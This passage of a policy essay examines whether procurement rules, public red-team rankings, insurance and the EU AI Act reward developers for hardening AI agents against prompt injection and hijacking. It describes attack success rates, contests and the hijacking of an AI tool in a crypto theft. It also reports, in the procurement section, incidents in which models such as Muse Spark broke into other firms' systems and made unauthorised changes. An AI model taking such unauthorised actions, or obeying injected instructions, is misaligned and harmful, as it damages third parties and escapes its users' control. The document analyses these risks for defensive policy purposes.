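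Although no attack succeeded in the 129 scenarios, the true share of situations where one could succeed might be as high as 2.3%, even if the scenarios were a random sample of real situations. In September, Anthropic explained that testers had generated the attacks in its browsing test against Opus 4.7 and then reused them on later models. If the July attacks had the same origin, nobody had yet tried to design an attack to get past Opus 5 and its safeguards together.

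The most direct evidence that testing changes products comes from OpenAI, which trained an automated attacker, GPT-Red, to find weaknesses so that the company could fix them before wide release. This resembles the encryption programme, in which vendors repaired the flaws that laboratories found, except that no customer required it. OpenAI built the attacker because human red-teaming was too slow and the usual tests no longer found much. Anthropic seems to use outside tests in the same way, to learn where its models are weak, whether or not any contract depends on the results.

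### Public rankings

Outside organisations now publish rankings that developers don't control. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* had reports on 78 models by December 2026. It keeps its test questions private and hides models' names from the people attacking them. In its November contest, about 4,500 people made 5.7 million attempts. Attacks succeeded least often against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra (0.3% of attempts) and most often against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (11.4%). Gray Swan's contests collect jailbreaks as well as prompt injections, so these rates aren't comparable with the ones above, but they show that Anthropic doesn't always rank first.

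Gray Swan has also raised its prize money, from $40,000 in the contest that Dziemian and colleagues studied to $300,000 in the one it launched in October 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). Larger prizes give skilled attackers more reason to take part, which makes the test more demanding.

FAR.AI, a research organisation, ranks models by how much it costs to jailbreak them reliably. Buyers should find this more useful than a success rate, because attackers have limited budgets. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026) reported that attackers could reliably jailbreak Gemini 3.1 Pro or Grok 4.5 for less than $300, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 withstood the same test. The attackers wanted help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, which would mainly harm people other than the model's buyers. A business choosing an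 email agent therefore has little selfish reason to care about this ranking, though a government does.

FAR.AI also proposed a minimum standard made up entirely of defences that at least one developer already uses. Lagging developers therefore couldn't credibly claim that nobody can meet it, but it wouldn't require the leaders to improve.

PromptArmor, a security company, tests models on business tasks such as recommending trades for a bond portfolio. Its *FrontierBreach* reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, and says no other known benchmark includes a successful attack on Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor sells protection against these risks, so it gains from finding them. But if PromptArmor is right, Google has made its models much harder to hijack since late 2025, when Gemini 2.5 Pro was the easiest model to hijack in Gray Swan's contest.

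### The US government's comparisons

CAISI has compared American and Chinese models on agent hijacking. In September 2025, it reported that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on the American models it tested. In a simulation, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details.

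CAISI has an interest in this finding, since its aims include supporting the adoption of American AI abroad and tracking competition with China, according to a March presentation (NIST, 2026). Still, the finding fits Google's later tests, in which the DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM models did badly. Google also has an interest in that result, but Gray Swan too found a Chinese model, Qwen3 VL 235B, among the weakest.

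The difference may come from open weights rather than nationality. The Chinese models in these comparisons have open weights, while the strongest American ones don't. Nemotron, the easiest model to break in November, is an American model with open weights. A developer that gives its model away earns less from each user and can't add safeguards to copies running on other people's computers, so it has less reason and less opportunity to harden the model. Comparing Chinese models with American open-weight ones would be a fairer test of whether nationality matters.

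The comparison doesn't seem to have made DeepSeek compete on security. Its V4.1 Flash model, released more than a year after the models CAISI first tested, resisted Google's weaker attacker in only 6 of 100 scenarios. DeepSeek may have improved from an even lower level, but it was still far behind.

Some politicians want customers to act on these findings. In a June 2026 letter about CAISI, Senator Ted Budd asked for information about weaknesses in DeepSeek's models so that businesses can "avoid unsafe Chinese platforms" (Budd (2026), in *CAISI Letter*). This information could help buyers, but it would give DeepSeek a reason to harden its models only if a better score could win those buyers back. If buyers reject a model because it is Chinese, it fails whether or not its developer has hardened it, so the test has no discriminating power for that developer.

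NIST also launched a general evaluation platform in July 2026, the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE). Organisations submit a task and a private dataset, developers volunteer their models, and NIST (2026) scores every model the same way in a closed environment. Because the test data are private, developers can't train on them. The first three tasks are image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety, so AITE doesn't yet measure resistance to attack.

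AITE could test resistance to attack later. A government department could submit an office task with hidden prompt injections, and NIST plans a public leaderboard with model names and margins of error. But a set of secret emails would still be a fixed test, and AITE would need an attacker that adapts. NIST had results from only one model at launch and plans to accept very few more in the initial phase (NIST, 2026), and developers who expect to do badly can stay out.

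### Do customers pay for it?

Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite a 2025 Pew survey in which 59% of Americans had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly. In a 2026 survey of 56 venture capitalists, 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good, so many of these investors apparently can't tell which companies have the practices they value.

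These answers record what people said rather than what they bought, and none is specifically about hijacking. Papakonstantinou and colleagues also mention surveys by Bain and IBM in which firms that invested in responsible AI were able to adopt AI faster, but this may be because well-managed firms do both. Better evidence would be buyers paying more for a more resistant agent, or a supplier losing a contract because of a poor score. The vendors that Kuehnert and colleagues interviewed hoped that rigorous tests would help them stand out, but this does not show that the tests led to sales.

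Customers have also kept buying models that score badly on resistance to attack. In July 2026, attackers were ten times as likely to succeed within 15 attempts against OpenAI's flagship model as against Anthropic's, yet OpenAI remained one of the world's largest sellers of AI. Its customers may prefer its prices or its models' abilities, rely on their own safeguards, or never have seen the comparison. Without data on why they chose OpenAI, we can't tell how much extra they would pay for resistance.

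Papakonstantinou and colleagues apply Akerlof's argument about hidden quality to firms that pay for safety teams and red-teaming. Their remedy is independent certification that buyers, regulators and investors can act on. A certificate earns its holder very little if it changes nobody's decision, even if the examiner is honest. For example, if a bank picks its email agent on price and only then notices its security badge, the vendor has earned nothing extra from the hardening behind that badge.

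### Could insurers supply the incentive?

Insurers could create a financial incentive to harden AI agents without any government purchase. Cross attributes to IBM an average cost of $5.89 million for a breach caused by prompt injection. Suppose a firm has a 2% chance of such a breach each year. Its expected loss is about $118,000 a year, and an agent that halved the risk would save it about $59,000. An insurer that could tell which agent the firm used, and how well that agent resisted attack, could pass on some of that saving as a lower premium. This would give the firm a reason to prefer the hardened agent and the developer a reason to supply it.

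Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that insurers, investors and users need reliable ways to verify that developers have the safeguards they promise. They propose giving independent auditors access to confidential information, such as training processes and internal records, and having them publish conclusions that outsiders can rely on. A firm building an email agent could then choose its model partly based on an audit, without having to run its own attacks on the model.

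The proposal has four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice, where auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. Brundage and colleagues recommend the second level as a near-term goal for the leading developers, and say the top two aren't yet feasible. They also want safeguards against companies shopping for a favourable auditor, a problem also seen under the Common Criteria.

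Timing is another difficulty because an insurance policy commonly lasts a year, but Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as models and software change. The insurer would have to keep monitoring the agent or make the cover depend on retesting after each major update.

Insurers may also decline to cover the risk. Some have sought permission to exclude AI from their policies, and Brundage and colleagues urge governments to approve or reject these requests quickly. An exclusion would leave the loss with the firm that uses the agent, which might make the firm choose more carefully, but it would also remove the insurer's expertise and premium discounts. The paper also recommends that governments require the frontier developers they buy from to carry explicit cover for AI risks, which would bring the insurer's judgment into the purchasing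 decision.

A private market for this has begun. The AI Underwriting Company, where two of the paper's authors work, combines a standard for AI agents with audits and insurance. That suggests some investors expect demand, but it isn't evidence that insured agents are harder to hijack or that their suppliers hardened them to get a lower premium.

### Who pays when an AI tool turns on its owner?

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). In November, Futurism reported on Binance's own investigation, which described months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool.

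Binance owned the tool, so the loss fell first on the exchange, or on its customers to the extent that it doesn't repay them. When a company rents the model behind such a tool, it can recover money from the developer only if its contract or the law allows. AWS, for example, states in its documentation that customers are responsible for preventing prompt injection. A developer can therefore lose a customer's goodwill in an attack like this without having to pay for any of the damage.

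An exchange has good reason to protect itself, because reducing the chance of a $6.3 billion theft by one percentage point is worth $63 million, over three times the cost of hardening in the earlier example. Few other firms have that much at stake. A developer that sells the same model to thousands of businesses will probably harden it to suit the typical customer and leave an exchange to add any further protection it needs.

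Hardening the tool might not have prevented the theft. Ori Segal, a security executive, argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026) that the tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI. Attackers who spend months on a job may have another way in. If hijacking the tool works 50% of the time and an unrelated route works 40% of the time, at least one of them works 70% of the time. Cutting the hijacking rate to 5%, a drop of 45 points, lowers the total to 43%, a drop of only 27 points. A sensible buyer would pay for that 27-point reduction, but the attack success rate for the tool alone would overstate its value.

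### Other reasons models may have improved

Better general abilities, which might help a model spot tricks, don't explain the gains well. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Sonnet 5 as less capable than the company's Opus and Mythos models, yet attackers succeeded against Mythos 5 about 32 times as often as against Sonnet 5 in the browsing test. Fable 5.1 was also far easier to hijack than Sonnet 5 in the September coding test. Differences this large between models that one company released within a few months suggest that training and safeguards matter more than intelligence.

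Developers more plausibly harden their systems because they fear incidents. EchoLeak, the flaw in Microsoft's Copilot, was an early warning, and developers sell agents with access to more and more of their customers' systems. A spectacular hijacking could make customers withdraw that access, which would hurt a developer more than scoring below a rival on a benchmark. This fear would explain why OpenAI built an attacker for its own use and why Anthropic made its combined safeguards the default in Claude Code, where they protect customers who never read a system card.

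Regulation has probably done less, at least in the United States. According to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026), the White House finalised a testing framework in August 2026, weeks after AI agents had broken into companies, but the tests are voluntary and measure how well models can hack others. A model could do well on them and still follow instructions from any stranger who emails it. European law puts more pressure on developers because it already requires those with the most powerful general models to report serious incidents.

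Reputation is the hardest explanation to separate from competition for customers. Anthropic presents itself as the safety-conscious developer, and a good security record helps it to recruit staff and influence governments as well as to sell models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt injection test. But without its production safeguards, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison, and helped most often with legitimate security work. These uneven priorities are roughly what paying customers would ask for. Customers lose money when a stranger hijacks their agent or when it refuses a reasonable task, but the harm from accepting a malicious request usually falls on somebody else.

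## What do current purchasing rules for AI demand?

Tucker reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (2026) that large technology companies were pitching ideas to the US government in August 2026 "to keep federal contracts flowing". This looks like an example of the incentive argument, since the firms were offering safety measures to protect their government business.

But the safety problem behind those talks was mostly models that seemed to go rogue, rather than attackers hijacking models. The White House met Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia on 4 August after several such incidents, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026). Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) describes one in which a testing company's mistake gave Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 internet access during a security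 test, and the model broke into another firm's systems and made unauthorised changes. Anthropic and OpenAI had already disclosed similar break-ins.

If a stranger's message orders the email agent to forward a contract and it obeys, the agent needed more hardening. If the agent forwards the contract because that seems the quickest way to finish its user's task, there is no attacker, and a prompt injection test wouldn't reveal the problem. Limiting the agent's access helps in both cases, but training it to ignore strangers' orders helps only in the first. So the August talks suggest that a threat to federal contracts gets suppliers' attention, but they don't show that suppliers hardened anything.

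None of the main US purchasing rules for AI requires a product to pass an adversarial test before the government buys it. The table compares these rules with a pending Senate bill and the EU's AI Act.

| Rule | Whom it binds | Duty most relevant to attacks | Check and penalty | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1513, US defence act for 2026 | Firms that develop, deploy, store or host AI under a Pentagon agreement | Follow the practices in a Pentagon security framework | Left to the Pentagon; the section names no penalty | No deadline for the framework; status update due 16 June 2026 |
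| Section 1533, same act | The Pentagon | Assess its major AI systems, including their security | A Pentagon team writes the framework; no penalty for a supplier | Framework due 1 June 2027, assessments by 1 January 2028 |
| Executive Order 14409 | Developers that volunteer | Give the government early access to new models | Government review under an unpublished framework; no penalty for staying out | Signed 2 June 2026 |
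| General Services Administration clause | Firms that sell AI under contracts containing it | Report any material weakening of safeguards within seven days | Automated government assessments; suspension or termination | 19 October 2026 |
| Pentagon guidance on neutrality | Pentagon buyers and, through contracts, sellers of language models | None | Vendors' documents; enforcement through the contract | 20 October 2026 |
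| Senate bill | Firms with Pentagon AI deals of $100 million or more | Report security incidents and weaknesses | Firms certify their own information every 90 days | Not yet law |
| Article 15, EU AI Act | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Resist attempts to alter a system's use, outputs or performance | Mostly self-assessment; fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | Originally 2 August 2026; the European Commission proposed a delay |

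### The defence act for 2026

Congress came closest to a security rule for AI suppliers in Section 1513 of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence policy law. The section requires the Pentagon to write a framework of security practices and then make contractors follow them. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), lists risks such as poisoned training data, theft and "adversarial tampering". The strictest requirements must provide protection similar to that of the government's national security systems.

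It is less clear whether contractors will have to resist prompt injection. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *CMMC for AI?* (2026), takes tampering to mean deliberately compromising hardware, software, data or processes, and a hostile email can carry a prompt injection without altering any of these. Section 1512, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), lists model tampering, prompt injection and jailbreaks as separate threats, so a contractor could argue that Congress left prompt injection out of Section 1513 on purpose. The Pentagon would have a good reply, because Section 1513 requires it to cover "all relevant aspects" of security and gives the list only as examples. Section 1512 itself puts no duty on suppliers, because the policy it requires is for the Pentagon's own use of AI.

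Section 1513 also requires the Pentagon to weigh the security benefits of any new requirement against how much it would slow AI development and deployment. The result will depend heavily on how officials value time. Suppose an adversarial test takes three months and prevents $20 million in expected losses. An official who thinks each month of delay costs $10 million would reject the test, while one who thinks it costs $5 million would accept it. The law calls for a transparent way of making such trade-offs but doesn't set a value for delay.

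The Pentagon had to send Congress an update on its progress by 16 June 2026. There is no public sign that it did, but the law doesn't require publication, so the committees may have received the update privately. Crowell & Moring note that CMMC, the security programme for defence contractors, started with a provision in the defence act for 2020 and became final only in autumn 2025. At that pace, AI suppliers would face the new rules in about 2031. Section 1513 tells the Pentagon to build on CMMC where feasible, but the Pentagon has suspended the programme's general requirement for outside assessment.

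The duty may also not cover some firms that build the underlying models. It applies to firms that have an agreement with the Pentagon, so a builder that sells only to a Pentagon supplier is bound only if the supplier's contract passes the duty on.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA* lists the section among the wins, and Crowell & Moring thinks the Pentagon is large enough that its requirements could become a standard for the general market. That would be the last step in the argument for high standards, but the Pentagon hasn't written the requirements.

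#### Testing the Pentagon's own systems

Section 1533 covers testing, which Section 1513 mostly leaves open. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (AGORA, 2025) requires the Pentagon to set up a team by June 2026 to develop a standard framework for assessing AI models. The framework must include performance standards, testing procedures and security requirements. The Pentagon must then use it to assess all its major AI systems.

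Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, note that Congress set no threshold for performance. A system could perform badly and stay in service, because the section doesn't tell the Pentagon to reject or withdraw anything. They also worry that the definition of a major system excludes any system with fewer than 500 users a year and any used only for research, so it could leave out a powerful agent that 50 intelligence analysts use.

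The assessments are due just over two years after the act became law, which is slow for a product that changes several times a year. By then, developers will probably have replaced most of the models in use when Congress passed the act. But the framework can also help with future purchases, because the team must write guidelines for evaluating models the Pentagon is considering. The framework must also let the Pentagon use other agencies' assessments, which could save suppliers from taking the same test twice.

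A pass mark would make the framework much more useful. Apollo Research's *Seven Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act* (2025) restates an earlier proposal that the Pentagon set acceptable failure rates in advance and compare test results against them. Apollo, which tests AI models, was mainly concerned with models that secretly pursue their own goals. The same method would suit prompt injection. For example, the Pentagon could set a maximum number of leaks in a fixed number of attacks.

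The same act's one firm exclusion, Section 1532, bans the Pentagon from buying or using AI from DeepSeek and from companies in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The section allows case-by-case waivers for purposes such as research. The ban may protect the Pentagon, but like any exclusion by nationality, it gives DeepSeek no reason to harden its models.

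### Early access to new models

Mayer Brown's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026) explains that Executive Order 14409 directs agencies to strengthen federal cybersecurity and sets up a voluntary framework for releasing advanced models securely. Participating developers give the government access to a model up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. According to a lobbying firm's analysis, BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a May draft had allowed 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14.

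Developers had begun to accept government testing before the order. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported in May that Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to evaluations before release, and that the government had renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Some of these firms may have wanted to protect their federal business, but they also had reason to fear compulsory testing, which the administration was reportedly considering.

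The White House finished its framework for testing AI models on time but wouldn't say what it contained, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). It had still not released the document on 10 September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Keeping the test attacks secret makes sense, but a supplier can't decide which defences to pay for without knowing what the government is testing for.

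The secrecy also favours the firms that officials briefed. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported fears that other developers wouldn't volunteer because they knew too little about the review. A Semafor column argued, however, that the government had little to hide because methods for evaluating these models are still immature. If that is right, secrecy does less damage, but firms also have no demanding standard to meet yet.

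The review also focuses mainly on how well models can attack others, rather than how well they resist attack. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, raised a similar concern in June, saying that companies must be careful about their models' potential as weapons (Stassis, 2026, *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*).

In May, officials were discussing a plan closer to a purchasing test. According to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026), it would have put the Pentagon in charge of safety testing, including checks for security vulnerabilities, before federal, state and local governments deployed AI. Two people familiar with the plan called it fairly far along. If a failed check could block a deployment, suppliers would have a direct reason to harden their products.

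The main civilian testing body has become less visible. CAISI, which published the comparisons of American and Chinese models, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) reports that it has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Unpublished results can still help the government choose a product, but they can't help a supplier win private customers.

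### Contract terms for civilian agencies

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the federal government, has gone further than the executive order. Its AI clause took effect on 19 October 2026 as a deviation from its normal regulations, so GSA didn't have to complete formal rulemaking first. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that contracting officers can also add the clause to existing contracts.

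The clause lets the government run automated assessments of a language model for bias, truthfulness, safety and "other factors determined by the Government". GSA could therefore test an email agent with prompt injections without changing the clause. It can also suspend a model at any time, whereas the June draft tied suspension to performance problems the contractor had not yet fixed.

This power makes the threat of losing business more credible, but suppliers still don't know how to avoid the loss, because the clause sets no maximum attack success rate. A firm that spends $20 million on hardening could still lose its contract over an answer that officials consider ideological, while a rival whose system is easily hijacked keeps its contract. Discretion is useful in an emergency, but a published limit on attack success would give suppliers a better reason to invest in hardening.

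Contractors must also tell the government within seven days about a material change that weakens a model's safety guardrails or degrades its performance. This would probably cover an update that made the email agent much easier to hijack, but it wouldn't cover an agent that was already easy to hijack when the government bought it.

Industry responded with criticism, and GSA received more than 75 comments over the summer. GSA then excluded most AI that contractors use only internally. It also capped what contractors can owe for removing a system after a termination for cause at 25% of the order's value. These changes may keep more suppliers in the market without making products easier to attack.

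Another change, which could matter more for hardening, is that the clause now passes duties down only to subcontractors that handle government data. Nvidia had argued that obligations "should follow the data, not the model's authorship". That makes sense for privacy, but a firm that builds a model without handling the data may be the only one able to train it to ignore injected instructions. The clause still puts some indirect pressure on the builder, because the main contractor must use "best efforts" to vet its AI subcontractors.

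### Truth-seeking and neutrality at the Pentagon

The Pentagon's guidance of 20 October implements a 2025 presidential order requiring federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that compliance with these principles is mandatory, but buyers can adapt the contract language to the risk of each purchase. The guidance includes templates for requesting evidence from vendors and making that evidence part of their proposals.

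Vendors will mostly show compliance through documents. The guidance accepts that a contractor further from the original developer may have less information about the model. This is realistic, since some vendors knew little about the models in their products when state and local agencies asked. But the same allowance would make for a poor check of resistance to attack, because it would require less proof from vendors who know less about their models.

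Neutrality and robustness are compatible, and a buyer who wants reliable answers should care about both, because an attacker who hijacks a model can make it give false or partisan answers. But a model that is neutral in ordinary use can still forward confidential files to an attacker who uses the right prompt.

GSA and the Pentagon issued these terms about 15 months after the president's neutrality order, which shows that the government can put new AI requirements into contracts fairly quickly. The comparison is slightly unfair to Section 1513, since asking for documents about neutrality is easier than designing a good attack test. The president's support for the neutrality order probably also made a difference.

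### The Senate bill on reporting

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, have proposed the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act of 2026. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes the bill as a way to use the Pentagon's purchasing power before Congress passes broader AI rules. The Pentagon would have 180 days from enactment to issue regulations.

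Large AI contractors would have to tell the Pentagon who can access their models' weights, how they protect those weights, and how people have evaded the models' safeguards. They would have to report national security incidents, such as stolen weights, within 72 hours. They would also have to report material weaknesses in a model and worrying behaviour within seven days of discovering that the problem is material.

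The bill covers both models that misbehave and models under attack. The email agent's developer might have to report a weakness that let researchers hijack the agent, as well as any unauthorised actions the agent took on its own. The Pentagon would learn about both, but the bill's security guidance would be voluntary, so the developer would have no new duty to repair the weaknesses it reported.

Reporting duties can also discourage firms from looking for problems. A developer that runs 10,000 attacks on its agent will have more to report than one that runs 100, and may look worse even if its product is better. A firm could also delay deciding that a weakness is material. The Pentagon could reduce this problem by requiring a minimum amount of testing and asking every firm how many attacks it ran and how many succeeded.

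### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act comes closer to making resistance to attack a condition of sale, and it covers sales to private customers as well as governments. High-risk AI systems must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, their defences must address poisoned data, poisoned components and inputs designed to make a model fail. An ordinary email agent would probably not count as high-risk, but one that screens job applications could.

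Technical standards will define much of what "appropriate" means. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, took on a supporting cybersecurity standard, draft prEN 18282. Once the EU formally recognises such a standard, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the matching legal requirements. Whether Article 15 rewards hardening will therefore depend partly on whether the standard requires testing with attacks that adapt to the product, or accepts documents and tests against a fixed set of known attacks.

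Most providers of high-risk systems can assess their own compliance, though some products, such as many medical devices, need an outside assessment. The Pentagon's experience with contractors that claimed to meet its security rules suggests that self-assessment can be unreliable. The European fines are large, but they will influence only firms that expect regulators to find violations.

The high-risk duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed tying the start to the availability of standards, with the duties applying no later than December 2027 for most high-risk uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. This would give providers time to read the standards before they have to comply. It would also reward firms that waited, and firms that hardened their systems early would bear the cost for longer before their rivals had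 to do the same.

Since August 2025, developers of the most powerful general models have had a separate duty to conduct adversarial testing. This duty is meant to reduce large-scale risks to society, so it doesn't guarantee that a customer's agent will ignore a hostile email.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The clearest recent use of federal purchasing power against an AI supplier concerned who controls how a model is used. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon wouldn't use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk. The government argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk, and Anthropic challenged the designation in court. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional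 retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court accepted the government's security argument and upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The dispute wasn't about how easily outsiders could hijack Claude, so it gave other suppliers a reason to think about their terms of use rather than their defences.

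### Will a government in a hurry enforce robustness?

Officials have a reasonable case for flexible rules. A January memo from the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, says that "speed wins" and that moving too slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment, according to Basumallik and colleagues. The White House's executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), credits American leadership in AI partly to a refusal to burden the industry with regulation. Even a perfectly tested model may be of little use if it arrives a year late and a rival military has already adopted better tools.

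Faster approval can improve security. Attackers succeeded far less often against Anthropic's Opus 5 than against a model the company had released about two months earlier, so a slow approval process could leave an agency with the older model, which is easier to hijack. Flexible rules also let buyers match security requirements to the risk. An agent that summarises public documents needs less protection than one that can read and send confidential email.

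A flexible rule can still limit how many attacks succeed. The Pentagon could set a higher limit for the document agent than for the email agent, and reject either one if it exceeded its limit. Without some limit, flexibility is hard to tell from the exceptions that weakened the Orange Book.

A June 2026 presidential memorandum on AI in national security tells agencies to adopt models quickly from several vendors and to assure that the systems they field are robust and controllable, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). Crowell & Moring expects assurance to become a contract requirement, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026).

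But the timetable favours speed. The memorandum gave agencies 120 days, until early October 2026, to update their purchasing processes so they could bring in new models quickly. The Pentagon's framework for assessing models isn't due until June 2027. Basumallik and colleagues say it is unclear how officials will coordinate the two. The House Armed Services Committee's May draft of the next defence act, *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, would add a programme for reporting AI vulnerabilities, but also a framework for deploying models faster.

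The demand for unrestricted use could also discourage suppliers from including some defences. The memorandum requires agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit government use of their technology, according to CFR's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. A filter that stops an agent from sending confidential files to an unknown address, for example, also limits what the government can do with the agent. A cautious supplier might leave the filter out rather than risk a dispute. The government can avoid this by controlling the settings, so that an official can approve the address when there is a good reason.

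The Pentagon also needs suppliers to keep updating their models, because attackers will find new weaknesses. But a supplier that can repair a model can also alter it in ways the government doesn't want. The Pentagon could test each update on an isolated copy before installing it, which would protect its control over the model while still allowing repairs.

Money isn't the main obstacle to hardening. In 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with four AI companies. If a quarter of that were profit, each company would have $50 million at stake, and spending $20 million on hardening would pay off if it raised the chance of keeping the contract by more than 40 percentage points. A good attack test with a firm pass mark might make hardening matter that much, but a form about neutrality or a duty to report weaknesses almost certainly wouldn't.
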